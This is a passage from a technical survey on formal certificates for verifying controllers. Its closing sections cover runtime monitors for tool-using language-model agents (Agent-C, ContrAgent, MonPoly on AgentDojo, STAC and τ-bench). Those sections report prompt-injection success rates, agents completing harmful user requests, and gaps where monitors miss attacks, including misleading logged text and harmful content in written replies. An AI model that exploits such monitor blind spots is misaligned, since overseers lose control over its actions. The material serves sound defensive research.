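| Stage in an attractor | Ranking function | the value falls until the play reaches the target |
| Nested stages of the parity recursion | Parity progress measure | a list of values falls at odd numbers and never rises |

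### Invariants and barrier functions

Once the policy is fixed, an *inductive invariant* is a trap for the environment that contains the starting states and no bad ones. Control engineers usually describe such a set with a *barrier function* $B$, which has to satisfy three conditions:

- $B(x) \leq 0$ at every starting state;
- $B(x) > 0$ at every bad state;
- if $B(x) \leq 0$, then $B(x') \leq 0$ at every state $x'$ that can follow $x$.

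For the one-neuron policy in the corridor, $B(x) = x - 3$ works because that policy never moves the robot from a position in $[0,3]$ to one beyond 3 metres.

Every safe closed loop has an inductive invariant, since the set of all reachable states is one, but writing one down is difficult. Most methods therefore fix a *template*, a general form with unknown coefficients, and search for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. The template can be too weak to prove that a safe system is safe. Suppose a robot stands at position 0 or 10 and never moves, and position 5 is bad. The robot is safe, but a linear $B$ that is at most 0 at both 0 and 10 is also at most 0 at 5, so no linear barrier function exists. The quadratic $B(x) = 1 - (x-5)^2$ works.

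A neural network is a much more flexible template, but training makes the conditions hold only at the sampled states. Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, point out that learned safety certificates, like learned controllers, generally lack formal guarantees. They treat the trained function as a candidate and look for a set that is actually invariant. Their algorithm is sound but may return no set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) applies the bounds from the previous section to the same kind of check, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) moves the check to run time.

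### Why a falling function forces a visit

A *ranking function* $V$ for a target $T$ gives every state a number that is at least 0. From every state $x$ outside $T$, whatever the environment does, the next state $x'$ must satisfy

$$V(x') \leq V(x) - 1.$$

Every play from $x_0$ then visits $T$ within $V(x_0)$ moves. To prove this, suppose a play stays outside $T$ for its first $k$ states, $x_0$ to $x_{k-1}$. Each of the $k$ moves out of these states lowers $V$ by at least 1, so $V(x_k) \leq V(x_0) - k$. Since $V(x_k)$ is at least 0, $k$ is at most $V(x_0)$.

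This also works for the corridor example, where a grid of one-metre cells failed. The robot moves forward at least 0.3 metres at a time and has to reach the charging bay at 3 metres. Let $V(x)$ be $(3-x)/0.3$ rounded up, and 0 inside the bay. $V$ falls by at least 1 with every move, and $V(0) = 10$, which is exactly the maximum number of moves from position 0.

A ranking function of this kind exists if and only if every state has some bound on the waiting time. The longest possible wait from each state is then a ranking function. The robot with an unbounded load has no such bound at the loading bay, so its ranking function needs ordinal values, as its attractor stages did. A computer can represent these values as pairs in dictionary order, with $(1,0)$ at the bay and $(0,n)$ at $v(n)$.

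### Progress measures for parity objectives

For a Büchi objective, the value may rise again after each visit to the target. A parity objective needs several values, because a visit to an even priority offsets earlier visits to lower odd ones.

A *parity progress measure* gives each state a list of ordinals, one for each odd number, starting with the highest number. When the play leaves a state with number $p$, the entries for odd numbers from $p$ upwards must not increase in dictionary order, and they must decrease if $p$ is odd. The other entries may change freely.

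Suppose again that the robot has to keep trying the crossing and eventually stop returning to its dock. The table shows a progress measure for the policy that sends it from dock to hall, hall to crossing, goal to junction and junction to hall.

| Vertex | Number | Entry for 3 | Entry for 1 | Next vertex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 3 | 1 | 0 | hall |
| hall | 1 | 0 | 1 | crossing |
| crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 | goal or hall |
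| goal | 1 | 0 | 3 | junction |
| junction | 1 | 0 | 2 | hall |

At the dock, the entry for 3 falls from 1 to 0 and can never rise again, so the robot leaves the dock and never returns. At the crossing, the entry for 1 may rise again. Except at the dock, the entries for 1 are the stages of the controller's attractor to the crossing.

As with the lists of ordinals in the proof for infinite graphs, the highest number that recurs can't be odd, because if it were, the entries from that number upwards would keep falling forever.

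### Searching for a measure on an infinite graph

In *Solving First-Order Fixed-Point Logics*, Kura and Unno (2026) use this idea to solve games described by logical equations over unbounded data. Each equation defines the largest or smallest set that satisfies a condition.

To show that a state belongs to the largest such set, we can present any set that contains the state and satisfies the condition. This doesn't work for smallest sets, because states can satisfy the condition by relying only on each other. An attractor is the smallest set whose members are in the target or can force the next move into the set. The set containing only the dock satisfies this condition because the robot can stay there, but by staying it never reaches the target. The local test failed for liveness for the same reason.

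Kura and Unno therefore attach a relation to every move. They build it from a progress measure so that any infinite sequence of moves that respects it satisfies the parity objective. This rules out circular support and lets them replace every smallest set in the equations with a largest one. The remaining task is to search for an invariant and a measure together.

In one of their examples, a number $x$ grows by 1 forever, and at any time the opponent can demand that a counter $y$ count from 0 up to $x$. No single bound limits the length of all these counts. The invariant $x \geq 0$ before the demand and $x \geq y$ after it, with $x - y$ as the measure of the remaining count, proves that every count ends.

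They prove that the method is sound and, for arbitrary ordinals, complete in principle, meaning that a suitable relation always exists when the property holds. But their solver searches only among lists of piecewise linear functions, and it makes the template richer when a search fails.

With five minutes per problem, the new solver solved 189 of 202 problems from temporal logic and 986 of 1,222 about whether programs terminate. MuVal, the older solver it builds on, solved slightly more, 192 and 1,016. The new method has to find more functions, while the older one has to keep copies of earlier variable values, and each solved some problems that the other couldn't. Without its optimisations, which mostly split the equations into independent groups, the new solver solved only 849 of the termination problems.

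### Training a certificate and then checking it

A neural network can also serve as a ranking function. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) uses one to check a digital circuit against an LTL formula. As in ordinary model checking, the method builds a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. It then trains a function $V$ that falls at every accepting state and never rises elsewhere, instead of searching for an accepting cycle. If such a $V$ exists, no run can visit accepting states infinitely often, so the circuit satisfies the formula.

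The method has three steps:

1. Simulate the circuit and the automaton from random states with random inputs, and record the moves.
2. Train a small network, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, until the loss is exactly zero on all recorded moves. The loss for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $\max(0,\; V(s') - V(s) + \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive margin if $s$ is accepting and 0 otherwise.
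3. Round the weights to whole numbers and ask an SMT solver for any move of the circuit that breaks the condition. If it finds one, add the move to the data and train again. If none exists, the proof is complete.

One of their examples is a buffer that fills up to seven packets, empties, and fills again. To prove that it is full infinitely often, one can let $V$ be the number of steps until it is next full, plus 1. With three packets in the buffer, $V$ is 5 while it is filling and 11 while it is emptying, so no linear function of the packet count would work.

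The experiments covered 194 tasks from ten hardware designs, with a five-hour limit per task. The neural method solved 180, compared with 156 for the better of two commercial tools, 117 for the academic tool nuXmv and 57 for ABC. Training usually took less than five minutes, and only four tasks needed another round of training after a counterexample. The SMT check took longer than the training on 97% of the tasks. On one design, a display controller, training never reached zero loss, and the method failed on all ten of its tasks. The better commercial tool solved all ten, so the failures were due to training and were not evidence of a fault in the circuit.

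The SMT solver checks every input, so the proof holds even when the environment is adversarial. The state spaces are finite, though often huge, so $V$ must have a lowest value. The network is the certificate, not the controller, and none of the ten designs contains a trained policy.

Abate calls such certificates "neural proofs". *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains networks as certificates for reaching a target, avoiding bad states, or both, in discrete-time systems. It trains them by minimising a loss derived from the conditions on the certificate.

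### Streett supermartingales for random environments

If the traffic turns the robot back at random with probability one half, the robot keeps delivering forever with probability 1. No ranking function $V$ can prove this, because the robot can move from hall to crossing and back, and $V$ would have to fall on both moves.

$V$ needs to fall only on average. Let $V$ be the expected number of moves to the next delivery under the policy that returns from the junction to the hall. Then $V$ is 0 at the goal, 3 at the crossing, 4 in the hall, and 5 at the junction and the dock. From the crossing, the next value is 0 or 4 with equal probability, so $V$ falls on average by 1, from 3 to 2.

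Probability theorists call a process a *supermartingale* if its expected next value is never higher than its present one. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, adapt the idea to Streett pairs $(R, G)$, where infinitely many visits to $R$ require infinitely many to $G$. A *Streett supermartingale* is a function $V \geq 0$ with positive constants $\varepsilon$ and $M$ such that

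$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')] \;\leq\; \begin{cases} V(x) - \varepsilon & \text{if } x \in R \setminus G \\ V(x) + M & \text{if } x \in G \\ V(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If such a function exists, the play satisfies the pair with probability 1. Abate and colleagues derive this from a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund, but a simple count shows why it is true. Consider the visits to $R \setminus G$ that come before the $k$-th visit to $G$. By then $V$ has gained at most $(k-1)M$ on average from the earlier visits to $G$. It has lost at least $\varepsilon$ per counted visit on average, and it can't go below 0. The expected number of counted visits is therefore at most

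$$\frac{V(x_0) + (k-1)M}{\varepsilon}.$$

A quantity with a finite average is finite with probability 1. So for every $k$, a play that visits $G$ fewer than $k$ times almost surely visits $R$ only finitely often.

The conditions need to hold only inside an invariant that contains the starting state. The robot's invariant leaves out the lift and the crash. A wrecked robot never delivers again, so $V$ would have to decrease forever if the invariant included the crash. A specification with several pairs needs one function per pair, and an LTL formula must first be translated into a deterministic Streett automaton.

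The function may depend on the exact odds even when the verdict doesn't. If traffic lets the robot through only one time in ten, the robot still delivers forever with probability 1, but the values above no longer work because the average next value at the crossing would be 3.6, which is higher than 3.

Abate and colleagues search for the function, the invariant and a policy with a single call to an SMT solver. They solved 11 benchmarks, each in 0.09 to 28.93 seconds. Each specification is about a single number, such as the temperature of a room, and the policies are linear formulas with at most one bit of memory. In one benchmark, a room loses heat to surroundings at 280 kelvin, and its temperature should eventually stay between 292 and 298 kelvin. The solver took about four seconds to find heating coefficients that make the temperature settle at about 294.5 kelvin.

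A safety shield makes this search much easier. For a harder temperature specification, finding everything together took 28.6 seconds. The total fell to 4.6 seconds, including 0.03 seconds of solver time, when the researchers supplied the invariant and used a shield with a fixed rule that cooled the room near its safety limit.

The algorithm is complete relative to its template, so if a linear certificate exists, a search with linear templates will eventually find it. Abate and colleagues leave open which random systems have a Streett supermartingale at all.

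### Probabilities below 1

Many systems have a small chance of failure that no policy can remove. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) proves lower bounds on the probability of success by combining two functions. One shows that the play probably never leaves a certain region, and the other shows that a play that stays there makes progress with probability 1.

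The safety function must be at most some negative number $\eta$ at the start, and it must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average per step. The region is where the function is negative. If the change in a single step always lies in an interval of length $M$, the probability of ever leaving the region is at most

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{8\,\eta\,\varepsilon}{M^2}\right).$$

In the paper's example, a number $x$ starts between 2 and 3, and each step adds a random amount between $-2$ and 1. If $x$ ever exceeds 100, it gets stuck there. The requirement is that $x$ be 0 or less infinitely often. The tool found the safety function $\tfrac{5}{16}x - 9$, with $\eta = -8$, $\varepsilon = 5/32$ and $M = 1$, so the probability of failure is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045. This bound is cautious because the function reaches 0 at $x = 28.8$, and the bound counts every walk that gets that far as a failure,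 although most of those would drift back.

They tested 11 combinations of specifications with two such one-dimensional walks, and proved a success probability of 0.9999 each time. The runs took 0.35 to 172 seconds. The controllers and certificates were degree-1 polynomials, so again there were no networks.

These certificates may not exist even when the specification holds. Suppose a robot on an endless line moves one step left or right with equal probability until it reaches its charger. It arrives with probability 1, but the expected time to arrive is infinite. A function $V$ that falls by $\varepsilon$ on average at each step would make that expected time at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, so no such function exists.

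### Language models that propose the proof

A certificate is much easier to check than to find, so it makes sense to have a language model guess one. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) have OpenAI's GPT-5 write proofs for games that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for such systems, checks every proof, so a bad guess costs money but can't produce a false theorem.

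In one of their five case studies, a forest department has to keep the numbers of prey $x$ and predators $y$ above given minimums. It may add animals whenever it gets funding, but the environment decides how long it has to wait for the next opportunity, and how many there will be. Between opportunities, the populations follow the equations

$$x' = ax - bxy, \qquad y' = dxy - gy.$$

If $x = g/d$ and $y = a/b$, both right-hand sides are zero and the populations stay constant. The department can top up both populations to these values, provided that neither population already exceeds its value and that both values are at least the minimums. The invariant is that each population lies between its minimum and its equilibrium value. The states that satisfy it form a trap for the environment, however long the wait and for all suitable values of the constants. GPT-5 found this argument and wrote it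 as a 49-line script, which includes some steps that look unnecessary but work around a bug in the prover.

The prover's built-in automation could not prove any of the five case studies. GPT-5 proved two when given the full record of its earlier attempts, and all five when it wrote itself a summary after each attempt. One case study, about a coolant system in a nuclear plant, had taken a human expert three days to prove. The first group of four parallel runs proved it in 47 minutes and cost $6.90 in model fees.

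Kabra and colleagues also had GPT-5 construct policies from an informal description. It worked backwards through the game and guessed the condition that should hold at each point, and the prover or an SMT solver checked each guess. GPT-5 succeeded on four of the five case studies, which cost $0.70 to $5.50 each, but ran out of its $10 budget on the coolant system. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, so that failure is weak evidence about what language models can do now. The resulting formulas describe a whole family of correct policies, and in that respect they resemble shields more than trained controllers.

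### Opponents, policies and failed searches

Of the five methods with measured results in this section, three treat the environment as an opponent and two only as random:

| Work | Environment | What it certified |
|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues | any input | digital circuits |
| Kura and Unno | opponent | logical equations, including program termination |
| Kabra and colleagues | opponent | hybrid games, with policies given as formulas |
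| Abate and colleagues | random | systems with one main variable, linear policies |
| Henzinger and colleagues | random | one-dimensional walks, linear policies |

A proof that assumes random traffic gives no guarantee if somebody deliberately blocks the crossing. A proof against an opponent holds whatever the probabilities of traffic are, but many useful requirements, such as the robot's deliveries, have no such proof.

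None of the five certified a trained neural policy. For safety, the small controllers in the verification competition come closest, since each came with a learned safe region for the verifiers to check. For liveness, an engineer could give a network verifier the trained policy and a ranking function, then have it search for a state where the policy fails to lower the function's value. This is a single query about one step, like the local test, so it should be feasible for controllers of similar size if someone can supply the ranking function.

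When a search for a certificate fails, the policy may still be correct. The template may be too weak, the solver may have run out of time, or training may have stalled. Henzinger and colleagues' tool therefore returns "Unknown" in these cases. Even a counterexample from the SMT solver refutes only the candidate function. It is a single move on which that function does not decrease, and the move need not be part of any run that violates the specification.

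A certificate for the other side proves that the property fails. MuVal and its successor search for both kinds of certificate at once, and 89 of the successor's 189 answers on the temporal-logic problems were proofs of failure.

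## Unknown dynamics, hidden state and language-model agents

A certificate's conditions concern moves, so checking them requires knowing which moves are possible. The strategies so far also require the controller to know which state it is in. Many trained controllers lack one or the other kind of knowledge, and language-model agents usually lack both.

### A robot with a poor sensor

Suppose the delivery robot's sensor recognises the dock, the crossing, the lift and the crash, but gives the same reading, "corridor", at the hall, the goal and the junction. The robot can turn left or right. From the hall, left leads to the dock and right leads to the crossing. From the junction, left leads to the hall and right leads to the lift. From the goal, both turns lead to the junction. At the dock, the robot stays if it turns left and leaves if it turns right.

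The robot has to keep trying the crossing and never crash. A policy that looks only at the latest reading makes the same turn in every corridor. If it always turns left, it never gets to the crossing. If it always turns right, it enters the lift after its first delivery.

The *knowledge construction* solves this by tracking the set $K$ of vertices where the robot might be. After an action $a$ and a new reading $o$, the set becomes

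$$K' = \{v' : v' \text{ gives the reading } o, \text{ and some } v \in K \text{ can move to } v' \text{ under } a\}.$$

$K$ starts as {dock}, and two right turns change it to {hall} and then {crossing}. If the next reading is "corridor", the traffic has either let the robot through or turned it back, so $K$ = {hall, goal}. The robot turns right. If it now reads "crossing", it was in the hall. If it reads "corridor", it must be at the junction, so it turns left. The robot never enters the lift and keeps trying the crossing.

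These sets are the vertices of a new arena, in which the environment picks the next reading. A set is bad if it contains a bad vertex. The controller always knows the current set, so the finite algorithms work again, provided the readings show every visit that the objective counts. Otherwise the sets alone are not enough, because the goal might belong to $K$ at every step even though the robot never goes there.

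An arena with $n$ vertices has $2^n - 1$ nonempty sets of vertices. The robot's arena has 127, of which only eight can arise, but an arena with 100 vertices has about $10^{30}$. A shield needs these sets too, because it may permit only moves that are safe from every vertex in $K$. Checking a fixed policy with finite memory is easier because the verifier has access to the whole arena even if the robot doesn't, so it can build the closed loop from pairs of vertex and memory state as before.

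### Hidden states and random moves

If the environment moves at random, the model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The controller receives signals instead of seeing the state, and can compute a *belief*, the probability of each state given the signals so far. The almost-sure question for a POMDP is whether some policy wins with probability 1. The limit-sure question is whether policies can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1, and the quantitative question is what the best winning probability is, up to a given error.

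Suppose every ride leaves the lift unsafe until a mechanic resets it, which the robot cannot see. The mechanic has a 50% chance of doing so in each minute. The robot must keep riding forever without a crash. If it waits ten minutes before each ride, each ride has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, so the robot eventually crashes with probability 1. If it waits ten minutes, then eleven, then twelve, and so on, its total risk is at most $2^{-10} + 2^{-11} + \dots = 2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. A longer first wait makes the risk as small as the engineer likes, but never zero. The robot can therefore win limit-surely but not almost-surely.

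The knowledge construction can't find this policy, because the set of possible states is the same after ten minutes as after twenty. Success depends on how fast the risks in an infinite series shrink. No algorithm can answer such questions for all POMDPs, as the table shows. The table follows *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the January 2026 AAAI conference.

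| Question | Reachability, any POMDP | Parity, any POMDP | Parity, revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-sure | exponential time | undecidable | exponential time |
| Limit-sure | undecidable | undecidable | exponential time |
| Quantitative | undecidable | undecidable | exponential time |

For parity objectives, the almost-sure question is undecidable even with two priorities. If the engineer accepts only finite-memory policies, an algorithm can answer that question in exponential time, but the other two questions remain undecidable.

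A POMDP is *revealing* if, each time the play enters a state, there is a positive probability that a signal identifies that state. If the lift has a display that sometimes shows whether it is safe, the robot can wait until the display shows that it is, and then ride forever with probability 1. Asadi and colleagues prove that in any revealing POMDP, if policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1, some policy achieves it.

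Their algorithm first finds the states from which the controller can win with probability 1 if it knows which state it is in. The best probability of satisfying the parity objective then equals the best probability of reaching one of these states and knowing which one it is. For the first step, *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) had already reduced the question of winning with probability 1 to a finite decision process over sets of possible states, which is the knowledge construction again.

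The condition is demanding because every state needs its own signal. The robot with three identical corridors doesn't meet it, although tracking the set of possible states was enough there. The algorithm also needs the exact transition probabilities, which a robot in a new building has to learn by trial and error.

### Why no number of test rides is enough

Suppose a system has two states, working and crashed. In the working state, the robot can ride lift A or lift B. One lift never breaks down and the other breaks down with probability $p$ per ride, but nobody knows which is which or how large $p$ is. The robot has to ride forever without crashing.

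After $N$ test rides, the probability that no lift has broken down is at least $(1-p)^N$. The learner then has to choose a policy without having seen any breakdown. Any policy rides at least one lift infinitely often, so no policy is good in both cases. Whatever rule the learner follows, in one of the two cases it chooses badly with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N$. To keep this below $\delta$, it needs

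$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, that is about 2,300 rides if $p$ is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since $p$ is unknown, no finite number of rides is enough.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, derive the same bound from a similar example with a third state. They also prove that an LTL objective is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnable exactly when a fixed number of steps decides whether the formula holds. PAC learning requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible success probability. The number of samples may depend on the size of the environment but not on its unknown probabilities.

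If the robot only had to survive 100 rides, a breakdown too rare to find in testing would be too rare to matter, but on an infinite run even the rarest breakdown happens eventually. If no fixed number of steps decides a formula, the play can repeat some loop any number of times and still go on to either satisfy or violate the formula. Yang and colleagues build two environments around such a loop. Each has an exit of probability $p$ that leads to success under one action and failure under the other, and the action that succeeds in one environment fails in the other.

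The result holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state. A simulator therefore doesn't remove the problem if the learner can run it but can't read its probabilities. In experiments with published learning algorithms, the number of samples needed for a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

### Why a reward does not replace the formula

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) independently proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety or reachability. It also examines the common workaround of turning the formula into a reward and training on that.

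Discounted rewards can make training favour the wrong policy even for reachability. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on arrival, multiplied by 0.99 for every move it takes. A fast route gets it to the goal in one move with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. A slow route has a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving on each move and never gets stuck. The fast route is worth about 0.89 points and the slow one about 0.09, so training favours the route that fails one time in ten. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example, but Alur and colleagues show that for any fixed discount factor and reward, even a reward with memory, some transition probabilities give the wrong policy the highest expected discounted reward.

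The long-run average reward works for reachability and safety. For reachability, the robot earns a point on every move after it reaches the target. The average reward fails for Büchi objectives, at least when the reward has finite memory and doesn't depend on the environment. A policy that keeps visiting the target forever, but rarely, can earn a lower average than one that visits often and sometimes gets stuck for good. Whether a reward tailored to the states of each environment could work is an open problem.

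### What extra knowledge buys

Guarantees become possible again if the engineer knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible move. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses the fact that, after $y$ tries of an action, the probability that a possible move is still unseen is at most $(1-p_{\min})^y$. If $p_{\min}$ is one in a thousand, 4,603 lift rides without a breakdown are enough to leave out the edge from lift to crash with 99% confidence.

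Whether a property holds with probability 1 on a finite Markov chain depends only on the chain's edges, so an engineer could reconstruct the edges from samples and then run the component search. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) distinguishes this from verifying a supermartingale certificate. If $p_{\min}$ is known, a learner sees progress towards the target within finitely many samples, but it still has to estimate expected values from data to verify the certificate.

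The bound $p_{\min}$ has to come from a source other than the test rides, such as an engineering analysis of the lift, because the rides cannot rule out a rarer breakdown. If the environment is an opponent, counting samples does not help, since an opponent can behave well throughout the test.

### What a learned world model adds

A *world model* is a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. Unlike the real environment, it gives a verifier a transition relation that it can query anywhere, enclose in bounds and combine with the policy. Every method for verifying networks in a loop then applies, but as with the imitated quadrotor, the proof covers only the model.

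Yang and colleagues point out that a small error in the dynamics can make the computed probability of satisfying an infinite-horizon objective arbitrarily far from the true one. Suppose the real lift breaks down once in a million rides, but the model, trained on a hundred thousand safe rides, predicts that it never does. Over 1,000 rides, the model underestimates the probability of a crash by at most 0.1 percentage points. Over an infinite run, the real robot crashes with probability 1, while the model still puts that probability at 0.

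For continuous motion, an engineer can include the model's error in the game. If the model's predictions are never more than 2 centimetres off, the environment can shift each predicted position by up to 2 centimetres. A policy that passes the local test against this stronger environment is safe in reality. But the error bound has to hold at every state in the region, and test data includes only some of them. Covering the states in between requires a known limit on how quickly the real dynamics change from one state to the next, and a collision or a slipping wheel can break that limit.

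### Where a language-model agent's arena comes from

Many language models now work as *agents*. The model reads a conversation, calls tools such as a database lookup or a payment, reads the results and continues. The earlier checks of language models as policies succeeded on tasks with at most a few hundred states. A general agent has no such list. If both the vocabulary and the context hold 100,000 tokens, there are

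$$100{,}000^{100{,}000} = 10^{500{,}000}$$

possible full contexts. The agent's own network is at least available to whoever runs it. For the users, websites and databases it deals with, there is no transition relation at all.

Researchers therefore build the arena over something coarser, usually the sequence of tool calls. An automaton can read this sequence and check a rule such as "identify the customer before opening an order", regardless of the model's internal reasoning or memory. It cannot detect anything that produces no event in the sequence.

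### Agent-C: is there still a compliant ending?

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call before it runs. A developer writes rules about which calls must come before or after others, with conditions on their arguments and on stored data. Agent-C translates the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call into a logical formula, then uses an SMT solver to check whether some finite continuation would satisfy all the rules. If none exists, it rejects the call and makes the model generate another.

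This check is weaker than solving a game, because the solver chooses the environment's answers as well as the agent's calls. On the robot's arena, the same check would allow the robot into the lift, because the lift works in at least one continuation. Similarly, suppose an agent that books a room must later pay for it, and payment requires a manager's approval. The solver accepts a booking made before approval, because the manager might say yes. If the manager refuses, the agent can no longer end the session without breaking the payment rule. An algorithm that solved the game would require approval before the booking.

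Rules about later calls are the nearest thing to liveness here, but they only have to hold by the end of a finite session. If the model tries to stop before making a required call, Agent-C ends the session with an error. The theorem guarantees that every session that ends normally is compliant, but not that a session will end normally.

The researchers tested Agent-C on 165 simulated customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark (115 retail and 50 airline) and on 34 tasks they added, in which the user tries to make the agent break the rules. No agent using Agent-C broke a rule or completed a harmful task. The solver rejects every call that breaks the encoded rules, so this result mainly confirms that the software works. The effect on usefulness was less predictable. The table gives the share of ordinary retail tasks that the agent completed without a violation.

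| Model | Unrestricted | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% |

The weakest model gained the most from the restrictions, because without them it followed the rules in only 38% of the tasks. In the harmful retail tasks, unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the user wanted 29% of the time. All the models are from 2025, so the unrestricted figures are weak evidence about current ones. The checks and retries added about 44% to the running time with Qwen3-32B.

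The rules cover only tool calls, so they do not apply to a disclosure in the agent's written answer. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the stored data. If a second program can edit an order between the check and the call, the guarantee no longer covers that order.

### Contracts with an assumption about the environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that splits each rule into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent, much like the mine pump specifications. It writes both in LTL over finite sequences and tracks each with an automaton. It blocks a proposed call if every possible continuation after that call would break the rule.

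This again checks only whether a good continuation exists. ContrAgent also rewrites its formulas step by step instead of building the whole automaton, so it can detect a violation later than the point at which it became permanent. If a rule requires a certain call as the next action, the system can block everything else. If the call only has to happen eventually, no finite sequence breaks the rule, so ContrAgent reminds the agent and records a failure if the session ends without the call.

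In live tests on seven customer-service domains, the researchers measured how often the agent completed permitted tasks and how often forbidden ones were stopped:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. Its verdicts depend on the calls, not on how well the model follows instructions.

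The contracts can still be incomplete. They caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark. Correcting the most influential observation, whether the main action had succeeded, raised this by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses come from rules the contracts don't contain.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that places an attacker's instructions in text the agent reads. Their contracts block a tool call if its target came from such text and isn't one of the task's legitimate targets. This lowered the attacks' average success rate across 22 models from 18.0% to 5.3%. That result somewhat overstates the contracts' benefit, because they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment doesn't have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool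 call, so no rule over tool calls can catch them. Some of these only distracted the agent, and others worked through its written reply.

### Monitoring recorded runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic with data and time limits, rather than running agents. Their five general rules each require earlier approval for a risky kind of action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending information out. All five refer only to the past, so they are safety rules, and the study includes neither liveness nor a game.

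The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo's recordings of GPT-4o and 71.8% of the 483 recordings in STAC, a collection of attacks in which harmless-looking calls add up to a harmful result. But they also flagged 29.3% of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs, which is far too many for a system that blocks actions automatically. They flagged only 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks before the harmful call. They flagged another 17.7% at that call and missed the rest.

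The main problem is that none of the recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user sends a single message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything. The rule "no payment without approval" therefore flags every payment, as a keyword filter would. In τ-bench, where the user can reply, 52.5% of the runs contain an approval before the agent changes any data.

Rules that use more of the history did better. One such rule flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, it cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are rough because there were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the reduction was clear when the researchers pooled the runs of many models.

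### Logged events and real effects

The history can be false. When Kekatos and colleagues added misleading text to the recordings, the rule about unknown recipients missed 94% of the payments it had flagged before, and a similar rule about email missed 99% of the emails. They then changed both rules to trust a recipient only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made itself. This removed the weakness they had tested without reducing detection, though an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the new rules. On recordings without an attack, the old and new versions gave identical results, so ordinary test data would not have shown which was sound.

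Four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC recordings. Their agreement is strong evidence that the software evaluates the rules correctly, but because all four read the same log, it doesn't show that the log is accurate.

The log can also differ from what happened even without an attacker. The entry "refund issued" records a tool's reply, but the money may not have moved. A tool that runs arbitrary commands produces the same kind of event whether it lists a folder or empties it, unless the rules depend on the command itself. ContrAgent can withhold a tool's result from the agent, but Xiao and colleagues note that this doesn't undo what the tool has done.

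Wins on a grid abstraction carried over to the real system because the abstraction had an edge for everything the system could do. Nobody has shown that an arena of tool calls includes everything the real tools can do, so the guarantees of Agent-C and ContrAgent apply only to logs. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every logged event, including a timestamp, the approval it relies on, and the state before and after the call. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined records time or state. If the state were read independently after each call, a monitor could at least detect when a tool's reply doesn't match its effect, though too late to prevent a payment or deletion.
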